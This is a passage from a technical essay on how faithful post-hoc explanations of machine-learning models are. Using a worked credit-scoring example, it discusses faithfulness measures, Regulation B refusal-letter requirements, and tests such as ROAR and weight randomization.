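Another weakness of the elimination test is that several explanations with no factor in common can pass it. For this applicant, delinquency alone would be enough for a refusal, and so would inquiries alone, or history together with utilization. All three explanations pass the test and none can be shortened, so the lender could choose whichever it found least awkward and defend it as correct. Sullivan uses the term "explanation hacking" for exploiting this kind of freedom to show people explanations they find agreeable. Counterfactual explanations are also open to it, because several can be true of the model and somebody has to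 choose which to report.

For an omission to be legitimate, the person relying on the explanation must also know about it. Physicists know that molecules interact, so they are not misled when the gas law ignores this. An applicant who receives a letter about delinquency and inquiries has no reason to suspect that anything else counted. The lender could prevent a false expectation by adding that correcting these two factors might not be enough, but the letter would still be a poor guide to getting approved because it would not tell the applicant what else to correct.

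Sullivan concludes that LIME, Shapley values and counterfactual methods are all at considerable risk of distorting factors that do make a difference. This judgment is qualitative and assumes that the methods aim to isolate the few factors that matter. As a remedy, Sullivan considers using several methods together, so that each covers what the others miss. That could work for engineers auditing a model, but there is no agreed way to combine conflicting explanations, and several explanations may only confuse an ordinary user.

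### Explanation as compression

Rudin's claim that explanations of black boxes must be partly wrong has a mathematical counterpart. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a compressed description of a model. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the right output for every input. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem states that, for a model f and an explanation g,

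if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x,

where c is a constant that depends only on the type of computer. The proof is short. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. Then f could not be more complex than g, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The theorem assumes that an explanation is a function that takes the same inputs as the model and gives the same kind of output. A surrogate fits this description, but the statement "a longer history would have led to approval" does not. It describes the effect of changing one input, and it can be exactly true however complex the model is. The theorem therefore does not rule out a company giving a refused customer a short and accurate account of their own case.

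The other assumption is that the length of the shortest program is the right measure of simplicity. No general procedure can calculate this length, and it may have little to do with the size of the network. If a network with a million weights had learned the credit formula exactly, the formula itself would still be a short program for it. An explanation could then be tiny compared with the network and always agree with it, yet compute the outputs in a completely different way, which the theorem does not address.

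The theorem guarantees only that the explanation and the model disagree on at least one input. It does not identify that input, which may be one that nobody ever submits. The short credit rule disagrees with the model on just one of the sixteen possible combinations of factors: a short history and high utilization, with no other factors present. Rao distinguishes the worst-case error, which is the largest error on any input, from the expected error, which is the average over the inputs that people actually submit. The rule's worst-case error is the largest possible, because it approves someone the model refuses. Its expected error is 2.8%, or 8.4% after the lender advertises to students. An assessor needs to know both errors and which applicants they affect.

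Rao also makes a stronger claim about functions with no pattern, such as a table of approvals and refusals filled in by coin flips. Rao's argument holds for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, almost all of which would be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for almost any explanation shorter than the table, which is wrong because an explanation could copy nearly the whole table and guess the last few entries. A trained network that does well on new cases has found some pattern, so it is not a random table.

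Rao shows that, for a given length, the best explanation of a model around one input never has a larger worst-case error than the best explanation of the whole model, because it covers fewer inputs. But people can also infer less from a narrower explanation. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what an explanation of one case reveals about a model's behaviour on other inputs. They start with all the models that fit what the user already knows, including the output for this case. They count an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how those models could classify a random sample of other inputs.

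Many common explanations fail this standard when there is no limit on the model's complexity. Suppose the lender truthfully tells an applicant that it would have approved them at 30% utilization. A sufficiently irregular model might still refuse them at 29%. If the lender can show that small changes in utilization produce only small changes in the score, and that the score at 30% is well below the cutoff, the applicant can safely rely on being approved at 29% too. Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals become informative under a limit of this kind, and that Shapley values become informative for decision trees of limited depth. They suggest giving users evidence about the model's stability along with the explanation.

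### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Even an explanation that leaves out nothing important describes only the model. Researchers often want more, as when they train a network to predict a disease and then explain the network in the hope of learning about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this step needs further evidence even if the network predicts perfectly and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Researchers test the predictions against outcomes and the explanation against the network, but neither test involves examining how the disease works.

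Their first example is a study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Maps of the image regions that influenced the output highlighted, among other things, the markers that distinguish left from right. The maps were correct about the markers, since swapping one between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers had nothing to do with the disease. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks had learned to tell the sources apart. The networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

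Testing a network at new hospitals reveals that it relies on a misleading pattern only if the pattern does not hold there. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position patients for an X-ray may be related to the diagnosis in the same way at every hospital available for testing. A network that relied on positioning would then pass every test. To detect this, researchers could look for a ward where staff position all patients identically, or alter images so that the signs of disease change but the position does not. Either way, they would need to know something about the disease or the hospitals that they could not learn from the network.

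Oh and Jin then imagine two networks that predict correctly for every possible patient. One works in the same way as the disease process and the other does not. Each could have a perfectly faithful explanation, but only the first network's explanation would also be true of the disease. A researcher with just one of the networks could not tell which kind it was. Building known causes into the network would help, but then the researcher would have supplied the knowledge of those causes.

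Oh and Jin accept that explanations can still help science by suggesting hypotheses, provided that existing theory or independent evidence supports those hypotheses or an experiment can test them. Their argument is convincing, and it also applies to lending. The credit formula adds 4 for a short history combined with high utilization, but this does not show that the combination causes people to default. It might just be common among people who have recently lost a job.

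The gap also affects practical advice. Sullivan points out that telling people how to reverse a decision requires knowing how the inputs affect one another in real life. For example, the applicant who scores 4 has only one problem, the combination. The model would approve this applicant if their utilization were lower, so they might open another credit card, which lowers utilization by adding unused credit. But applying for the card also creates a recent inquiry, which adds 2.5 to the score, and the lender refuses again.

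### Questions to ask about a simplification

An assessor can put the following questions to whoever produced the explanation:

1. What will the reader use it to decide? The answer should be specific enough to check, such as "whether to clear the delinquency before applying again".
2. What did you leave out, and was it because it was small, rare or hard to express?
3. Does the answer to the reader's question change if you vary the omitted part and run the model again? If nobody has tried, the omission is a guess.
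4. Could you have given a different explanation of the same length that was equally correct? If so, ask who chose this one and on what grounds.
5. Which inputs does the explanation get wrong, and which people have them? A percentage alone does not answer this.
6. How far from the original case should the reader rely on it, and what evidence is there that the model behaves regularly over that range?
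7. Will the reader know that something is missing? One way to find out is to show the explanation to a few people and ask what they think would change the result.
8. Does the explanation support a claim about the world, such as what causes default or what an applicant should do? If so, ask for evidence that does not come from the model.

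## Stating what an explanation claims and choosing a measure

Suppose a lender tells the applicant with all four factors that delinquency mattered. Whether this is true depends on what "mattered" means. Removing the delinquency lowers the score from 9.5 to 6.5 but does not change the decision, because 6.5 is still above the cutoff of 2. A delinquency alone gives a score of 3, which is enough for a refusal but not for a score of 9.5. "Mattered" could also mean that delinquency contributed more to the score than any other factor. Delinquency has the largest Shapley value if the reference input is an applicant with no factors, but not if the reference is an approved applicant who already has a short history, because utilization then receives 4 and delinquency 3.

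No single test covers all these readings, so an assessor has to pick one specific claim about the model that a reader would take from the explanation. The explanation is then faithful to the extent that the claim is true.

### Why the usual definition is not enough

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a map of important words as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, and researchers can stress-test that claim. Their 2020 follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, calls the general requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete".

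Some text classifiers have two components, a selector that picks out some words and a predictor that classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers usually accept the highlighted words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for the other. The predictor could then infer the class from the words' positions and ignore what they mean. A person looking at the highlights would naturally assume that their meaning mattered.

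To find out whether this could happen in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate model to guess the classifier's decisions from the positions of the highlights, without the words. On film reviews, where random guessing would be right half the time, the model was right 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another. This shows that the positions carried information about the decision, though it does not prove that the predictors used them. The usual definition of faithfulness does not rule out their use.

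The selector could also determine the answer from one phrase and pass the predictor a different phrase that is likely to produce the same answer. The highlighted phrase would then look sensible but have little to do with the real decision. In both cases, the predictor received only the highlighted words, but their meaning may not have determined the answer.

Knowing how people will use an explanation helps to identify what it claims. Someone disputing a decision may object that the model ignored an important passage, but this objection makes sense only if the words outside the highlight had no influence. A developer looking for a fault wants to know whether the model used the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. Highlights from a selector that secretly makes the decision would mislead both of them.

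### Three choices in every measure

Once the claim is clear, the assessor needs a measure. Shanklin and colleagues show that a wide range of measures for attributions and rationales come down to three choices:

- which comparison inputs to run through the model,
- what counts as success on each one,
- how to combine the results into a single number.

They show this by rewriting eight published measures in a common form that preserves how each original measure ranks any two explanations. Three of the eight are enough to show how much the choices matter. In the formulas below, s is the model's score and x is the original input.

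Infidelity is a measure for attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²,

where φ is the list of attributions and I is a change to the input. For yes-or-no factors, φ · I is simply the sum of the attributions of the removed factors. The formula compares this predicted fall in the score with the actual fall, squares the error, and averages over all the changes that the assessor has chosen to try. Lower is better.

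The other two come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. They apply to a rationale R:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R),

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone).

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's score falls when the features in the explanation are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much the score falls when all the other features are removed. Despite the name, lower is better, because the features in a sufficient explanation should be enough to preserve the score.

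| Measure | Comparison inputs | Success | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Any set of changes the assessor chooses | The attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all of one size, removed | Larger attributions go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | One input, without the rationale | The score falls | None needed |
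| Sufficiency | One input, with only the rationale | The score holds up | None needed |

DeYoung and colleagues defined their two measures on the model's probability for the predicted class, but the calculations below use log-odds. This doesn't change which of two rationales scores better for a given applicant, because each measure depends on a single comparison and a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. It could change the result for infidelity, which depends on the sizes of several errors.

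### Two reasons for one refusal

Take the applicant with all four factors again, and suppose the lender has room to name two. History and utilization are interchangeable in this model, so there are four cases:

| Named factors | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| History (or utilization) and delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
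| History (or utilization) and inquiries | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| History and utilization | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Delinquency and inquiries are the best pair by sufficiency, which measures the effect of keeping only the named features. History and delinquency score higher, 7 against 5.5, on comprehensiveness, which measures the effect of removing the named features. The rankings differ because history and utilization contribute 4 points only when both are present. Removing history alone therefore loses all 4 points, while keeping history without utilization preserves none of them.

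If every factor added a fixed amount to the score, this could not happen. Removing the named factors would lower the score by the same amount that it retained when only those factors were kept, so the two measures would always add up to 9.5. They do for delinquency and inquiries, but for history and delinquency they add up to 13.5. The total is 4 too high because this rationale includes history but leaves out utilization.

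This lets an assessor check for interactions with little computation. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference score, the named factors must interact with the ones left out. Interactions may still exist when the two do add up, because several could cancel out. Jacovi and Goldberg list independent contributions as one of the assumptions behind tests that erase parts of the input, but they explicitly decline to endorse it.

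A rationale's length also affects both measures. In the credit model, naming more factors can never make either number worse, and naming all four gives a perfect result on both, so comparing a two-factor rationale with a four-factor one would mostly favor the longer one. For attributions on text, DeYoung and colleagues address this by building rationales from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaging the results.

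### Two attributions for the same score

Attributions raise the same difficulty. This applicant's Shapley values for history, utilization, delinquency, and inquiries are (2, 2, 3, 2.5). An alternative attribution, (4, 4, 3, 2.5), lists how far the score falls when each factor is removed by itself. The table compares the two on infidelity, where lower is better, and faithfulness correlation, where higher is better, for every possible number of factors removed at a time.

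| Factors removed | Infidelity of (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | Infidelity of (4, 4, 3, 2.5) | Correlation for (2, 2, 3, 2.5) | Correlation for (4, 4, 3, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 0 | −0.75 | 1 |
| Two | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| Three | 2 | 8 | 0.95 | −0.92 |
| All four | 0 | 16 | Undefined | Undefined |

When the assessor removes one factor at a time, the Shapley values are off by 2 for both history and utilization and right for the other two factors, so the average squared error is (4 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 2. The alternative makes no errors. When the assessor removes all four factors at once, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 9.5. The alternative predicts 13.5 because it counts the joint effect twice, so its squared error is 16.

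The correlations change more sharply. When one factor is removed at a time, the correlation for the Shapley values is negative, meaning that larger attributions tend to go with smaller falls. When three are removed at a time, it is close to 1, even though the model, the applicant and the attribution are the same. Two of the correlations also differ where the infidelities are equal, which is possible because correlation ignores absolute size. Doubling all four Shapley values would leave their correlations unchanged, although they would then predict a total fall of 19.

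Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the choice of comparison inputs determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. If the assessor removes features one at a time, the best attribution is the list of single effects. Shapley values are best under a particular weighting, which for four factors requires the total to match exactly and counts each removal of one or three factors twice as heavily as a removal of two. If the assessor makes very small changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each feature. If the assessor compares the original input only with the reference, every attribution with the right total scores perfectly. For the credit applicant, one such attribution is (9.5, 0, 0, 0), which assigns the entire total to the short history.

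A report of "low infidelity" means very little unless the assessor also states the comparison inputs. A developer who uses the same comparison inputs to produce and test an explanation should expect a good result, but it would be weak evidence for any other use of the explanation.

### What American law requires of a refusal letter

These choices have practical consequences under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision, and a refused applicant is entitled to specific reasons. Under the official interpretation by the federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (*Comment for 1002.9*). The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason,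 and it must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit.

The standard is loose in other respects. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The regulation does not require a fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. It also does not prescribe one method of choosing them. For example, a lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or below the average for all applicants.

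Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a traditional scorecard, where a lender adds up points. In the credit model, history and utilization have no separate scores, because neither adds anything without the other. The regulation's phrase "actually scored" covers both factors, but its examples don't show how to rank them.

The duty to give reasons has survived two recent changes. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records that in May 2025 the bureau withdrew a 2022 circular about refusal notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. As Shanklin and colleagues point out, the circular had only clarified that the existing duty applied to such models. In April 2026, the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice could be unlawful because of its disproportionate effect on a group. The removal took effect on 21 July, according to the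 law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The other changes in the bureau's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, concern special-purpose credit programmes and discouraging people from applying, and the notice requirements remain in place.

### How a bank would choose the reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examine the Shapley procedure of Nair and colleagues, for which Wells Fargo later filed a patent application. In this procedure, an analyst first groups related features into factors. The factors with the largest shares of the gap between the applicant and an approved reference become the reasons given in the letter.

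The grouping of features can change which reasons a refusal letter gives. In a simulated example with ten features, Nair and colleagues explain the refusal of an applicant with an 85.8% risk of default. The number of accounts at least 30 days past due accounts for 31.3% of the gap, the total amount past due for 28.9%, and the age of the applicant's oldest credit for 26.5%. A letter with two reasons would describe late payments twice and omit credit age. After grouping, late payments account for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%, with a small negative share for balances, so the letter would name both.

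The procedure was proposed as a way to choose reasons, but Shanklin and colleagues show that it implies a measure of faithfulness. Among letters of a fixed length, it picks the one with the highest correlation, across sets of factors, between how far the score falls when the analyst replaces a set with its reference values and the fraction of the letter's named factors in that set. The sets have the same weights as in the Shapley result of Yeh and colleagues, except that the set of all factors is left out. For the applicant with all four factors, the correlation is 0.69 for the letter naming delinquency and inquiries, 0.60 for history and delinquency, and 0.43 for history and utilization.

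Anyone who defends the bank's letters as faithful therefore has to defend this ranking method. Its reference profile and its treatment of joint effects are both open to question.

### Why the reference should lie near the approval line

In their illustration, Nair and colleagues set every feature of the reference at a favourable level, the 75th percentile. The reference has a default risk of 1.6%, while the lender approves anyone up to a limit of 25%. One refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%. In log-odds, only about 7% of the gap between this applicant and the reference lies above the limit. The other 93% is the difference between a barely acceptable applicant and an excellent one, but the procedure divides that part among the reasons for refusal too.

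Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should lie close to the approval line. A refusal letter should explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and an applicant did not need to be excellent to get approval. The first method in the official interpretation compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the approval line. A letter meant to teach applicants how they fell short should also compare them with the standard they missed. The bank's procedure allows such a reference. Nair and colleagues mention the nearest point on the approval line as an option, but they note that the line is an estimate and that a reference that changes with every applicant may be hard to explain to customers.

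These arguments seem right, but they don't settle which reference to use, because several profiles can be equally near the line. In the credit model, applicants are approved if they have none of the factors, only a short history, or only high utilization, and all three kinds have exactly the same score. The letter to an applicant with all four factors names delinquency and inquiries if the comparison is with the first kind, utilization and delinquency if it is with the second, and history and delinquency if it is with the third. A lender therefore has to justify its choice of profile as well as the profile's distance from the line, or average over several profiles.

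### What a letter with two reasons leaves out

With the first of these references, the letter omits history and utilization because the Shapley values split their joint effect, even though correcting either one would lower the score the most. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this split supports the ranking only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility for the gap. The regulation does not require that reading, and a letter that lists reasons without amounts does not show how the joint effect was split.

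The law's purposes favor a different ranking from the bank's. Congress wanted the letters to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and also to help people improve their applications or find errors in their records. For the second purpose, a factor belongs in the letter if correcting it would make a large difference. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which ranking should replace the bank's, because ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can miss a joint effect.

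For this applicant, though, the number of reasons is a bigger problem than their order. Approval would take three corrections, so a letter with two reasons can't list them all. A letter with the top three reasons in the Shapley ranking would list delinquency, inquiries and either history or utilization, and correcting those three would be enough for approval. Shanklin and colleagues compare only letters of equal length, so they don't consider adding a reason, but the CFPB's guideline of four reasons would allow it.

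### Unfinished requirement or poor measures?

Researchers draw different lessons from this kind of disagreement. Lyu and colleagues complain that studies typically test faithfulness in only one way, sometimes on problematic assumptions, and reach incompatible findings. In a 2025 comparison quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Others have doubted whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for networks that process graphs.

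Shanklin and colleagues think most of the disagreement has another source. In their view, the measures all require an explanation's claim to match the model's behaviour, but that requirement does not specify what the explanation claims, and each measure defines the claim differently. The researchers construct a small artificial model and three attributions for the same output, and each attribution ranks first on a different measure: infidelity, sufficiency or comprehensiveness. The rankings differ because the measures are defined differently, so more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement.

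The credit model supports this. Every number above is exact, with no sampling and no uncertainty about how the model works, but the measures still disagree because they test different things. Each result is correct for what its measure tests. Removing one factor at a time favours (4, 4, 3, 2.5), whose two largest entries are history and utilization. Sufficiency favours delinquency and inquiries, and comprehensiveness favours delinquency with history or utilization.

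Their argument is less conclusive about the whole field because, as they acknowledge, they consider only measures that test a fixed model by comparing its scores on different inputs. Someone might hold that an explanation is faithful only if it matches the network's internal computation, which would be a real dispute about what faithfulness is that their framework doesn't cover. The treatment of joint effects in refusal letters also shows that one can use the framework to identify an unsettled choice without settling it.

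Not every measure is a good one. An infidelity of zero for (9.5, 0, 0, 0) is evidence that the attributions have the right total, but not that the short history contributed 9.5. Yeh and colleagues give a more extreme example with sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect result, yet they call such an explanation vacuous. An estimate from a few random comparisons can also vary from run to run, and removing features can produce inputs unlike anything the model was trained on.

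The two views are compatible if one judges a measure only after fixing the claim it should test. Two measures that disagree may both be sound if they test different claims, but at least one is wrong if they test the same claim. A measure is also poor for a claim if it gives good scores to explanations that plainly violate the claim, and anyone can check this by including an explanation known to be false. Researchers have tried a version of this check by counting how often a measure scores faithful explanations better than random ones.

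### What to write down before testing

An assessor should settle every choice about measurement in writing before seeing the results, and justify each by what the explanation is for. Otherwise, a lender that calculated both comprehensiveness and sufficiency could report only the one that favoured its letters. The assessor should also set a pass mark in advance. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a perfectly faithful explanation practically unattainable and want researchers to establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful, possibly only for some tasks or kinds of input.

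For letters that are meant to help people reapply, the record might look like this:

| To settle | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Correcting every factor named in the letter would have led to approval |
| Output | The decision, with the cutoff at 2 |
| Reference | An approved applicant with none of the factors |
| Comparison inputs | Each refused applicant's file, with all the named factors corrected together |
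| Success | The model approves |
| Combination | The share of refused applicants for whom this works, overall and for each combination of factors |
| Pass mark | 99% overall, and at least 95% for every combination |
| Explanation that must fail | A letter naming only inquiries, for someone who also has a delinquency |

Suppose the lender tests its two-reason letters this way on the population from earlier, in which 4,680 of every 10,000 applicants are refused. An applicant with a delinquency, a short history and high utilization receives a letter naming delinquency and one of the other two, and correcting those is enough for approval. The letters fail only for the 30 applicants who have all four factors, so the overall success rate is 99.4%, above the pass mark. But the success rate for that combination of factors is zero, so the letters fail the test, and the lender would have to give those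 30 people a third reason.

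## Testing surrogate models and feature attributions

A refusal letter can make a single claim, which the lender checks by correcting the named factors and running the model again. Surrogates and feature attributions are harder to test, because readers treat every coefficient or score as a prediction about how the output would respond to a change. An assessor can work through these steps, starting with the cheapest:

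1. Measure how well the surrogate matches the network near the case, on comparison inputs that played no part in fitting it.
2. Produce the explanation again with a different neighbourhood, random seed and reference input.
3. Remove features in order of importance and watch the output.
4. Replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes.
5. Train a copy of the network on data with a known shortcut and see whether the explanation reveals it.

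An outside auditor who can query the model could run the first three tests, at least in their simple form. The other two require the weights or the training data.

### How closely a surrogate fits

Take the applicant whose only problem is a short history combined with high utilization, and who therefore scores 4. With delinquency and inquiries left out, there are four versions of this file. If the analyst counts all four equally, the best-fitting weighted sum is

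log-odds ≈ c − 1 + 2 × H + 2 × U.

| Version of the file | Model (above c) | Surrogate (above c) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history and high utilization | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Short history only | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| High utilization only | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate reproduces. The surrogate's squared errors add up to 4. The model's scores average 1, and their squared differences from that average add up to 12. R-squared is therefore 1 − 4/12, or about 0.67.

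Analysts normally present such an explanation as a bar chart, here with a bar of length 2 for each factor. The chart omits the constant and the errors, so it looks the same as the chart for a model that actually adds 2 for each factor, which the explanation would fit with an R-squared of 1.

Whether 0.67 is good enough depends on what the analyst claims. With the cutoff at 2, the surrogate gets all four decisions right, but it predicts that a longer history would lower the score by 2, when the actual fall is 4. No other weighted sum of the two factors fits these versions better. To improve the fit, the analyst would have to add a term for the combination of the factors, which makes the fit perfect. Sun describes a similar extension for text, using a table of scores for pairs of words. In a fact-checking example, the name "Rodney" appears in both the claim and the evidence. This match supports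 the answer, but a score for a single word cannot represent it.

R-squared can also rise without the surrogate becoming more accurate. If delinquency and inquiries vary too, there are sixteen versions, and the surrogate is still off by exactly 1 on each. R-squared rises to 0.85 because the two added factors contribute a lot of variation and the surrogate gets them right. But the surrogate now gets two decisions wrong, approving an applicant whose only problem is a delinquency and another whose only problem is recent inquiries, both of whom the model refuses. These are only two of the sixteen versions, but they could make up as much as 36% of the lender's applicants. As with the short rule that matched 97.2% of decisions, the assessor needs to know whom the errors affect.

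The comparison inputs for this test should not be ones used to fit the surrogate. Suppose an analyst fits a surrogate with 30 coefficients and a constant to the network's outputs on 40 inputs. Even if those outputs were pure noise, R-squared on the same 40 inputs would average about 0.77. On new inputs drawn in the same way, the surrogate would do no better than guessing the average output.

### Changing the neighbourhood, the seed and the reference

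Narrowing the neighbourhood raised LIME's coefficients for history and utilization in the earlier example. The next table shows the R-squared of surrogates refitted for this pair with the same three settings, calculated with the same weights as the fit.

| Weight after each changed factor | Coefficient of each factor | R-squared | Error if the applicant corrects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
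| Halved | 2.7 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| Cut to a tenth | 3.6 | 0.95 | 3.3 |

The explanation with an R-squared of 0.95 is better for an applicant who corrects one factor but much worse for one who corrects both, because the case with both factors corrected hardly counts towards the fit. A lender could raise R-squared and make the explanation look much better simply by narrowing the neighbourhood, so the figure means little unless the neighbourhood's width is reported too.

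Explanations can vary with the random seed because most programs estimate them from a sample. To estimate Shapley values for the applicant with all four factors, a program might switch the features in 25 random orders. Each order gives the whole joint effect to either history or utilization. In about 23% of runs, chance alone would rank one of them above inquiries and change the reasons in a two-reason letter. This would almost never happen with 400 orders. Repeating the calculation with several seeds reveals the problem even if nobody knows the true values.

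Shapley values depend on the choice of reference input, and more sampling does not settle that choice. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues built a small dataset with two groups of people and computed Shapley values for one member of the first group. When they compared that person with everybody instead of with their own group, almost the whole attribution moved from one feature to the other. They also ran four explanation methods on a single prediction about a person's income and got four clearly different charts.

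Only some of this variation is a fault. An explanation that changes with the seed is unreliable, since the seed has nothing to do with the applicant. But changing the reference, the width or the model changes the question, so the answer may properly change too. Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions in a diabetes dataset but could get different Shapley values even where they agreed. The two models may reach the same prediction in different ways.

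### Removing features in order of importance

If an attribution ranks the features correctly, removing the top-ranked ones first should make the output fall quickly. For the applicant with all four factors, who starts at 9.5, the scores fall as follows:

| Order of removal | Scores after one, two, three and four removals | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: delinquency, inquiries, history, utilization | 6.5, 4, 0, 0 | 2.6 |
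| Effect of removing each alone: history, utilization, delinquency, inquiries | 5.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0 | 3.4 |
| Best possible: history, delinquency, inquiries, utilization | 5.5, 2.5, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
| Random order, averaged over all 24 | 6.1, 3.4, 1.4, 0 | 2.7 |

The Shapley order does only slightly better than a random one. The order based on removing each factor alone does worse than random, even though it gives the exact effect of each single removal. Once history has been removed, also removing utilization has no further effect. A poor result can therefore come from an interaction between features, and an assessor should always include a random order for comparison.

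Setting a factor to zero in the credit model always produces a possible applicant, but real features depend on one another. If an analyst sets the number of overdue accounts to zero but leaves the amount overdue at $3,000, no applicant could have the resulting file. Training does not prepare the network for such a file, so its output may change because the file is strange rather than because the feature is important.

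In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a uniform colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

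### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this observation into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In every training and test image, the analyst removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Accuracy should fall further when the method is better. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each setting and compared 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs.

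The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, all widely used, did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from several noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

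Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but it tests a different network from the one that needed explaining. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on attributions that contrast two classes, points out that ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose again that every applicant with a delinquency also has a debt collector's flag, which the lender's model ignores. A correct attribution would rank delinquency highly. If delinquency were removed, a retrained model would learn to use the flag and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution would appear worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and suggest removing features at several levels to find the point where no redundant copy remains.

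A more recent objection concerns the shape of the regions the analyst removes. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred finished attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 for a variant called ROAD.

Their experiment with random removal suggests why. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were right 71% of the time when half the pixels were removed at scattered points, but only 28% when the removed half was a single random rectangle. A network can use neighbouring pixels to make up for scattered losses, but not for a missing block. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of the methods' success may have come from the shape of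 the removed area.

To answer a question about one particular network, an assessor can replace features with values from similar real cases, keeping related features consistent. Retraining is the wrong test for such a question. Madsen and colleagues favour exploring models whose design makes faithfulness easy to measure. For example, a developer might hide random features during training so that inputs with missing features resemble the training data.

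### Randomizing the weights

An explanation of what a network learned should change if the learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a network's output. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output, and recalculated the map after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network to memorize them, and compared its maps with those from a network trained on the correct labels.

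When the network's weights were randomized, maps from the plain gradient changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the last layer of pattern detectors. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without any training, so they would not help an engineer find a fault in the network.

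With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization, but the correlation between the original and new signed scores dropped to zero almost immediately. People comparing the pictures by eye could easily have missed the change.

Later work weakened the case for judging a method by this check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. In its tests on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. But when an image contains a single object on a blank background, almost any map will outline that object, whatever the network has learned.

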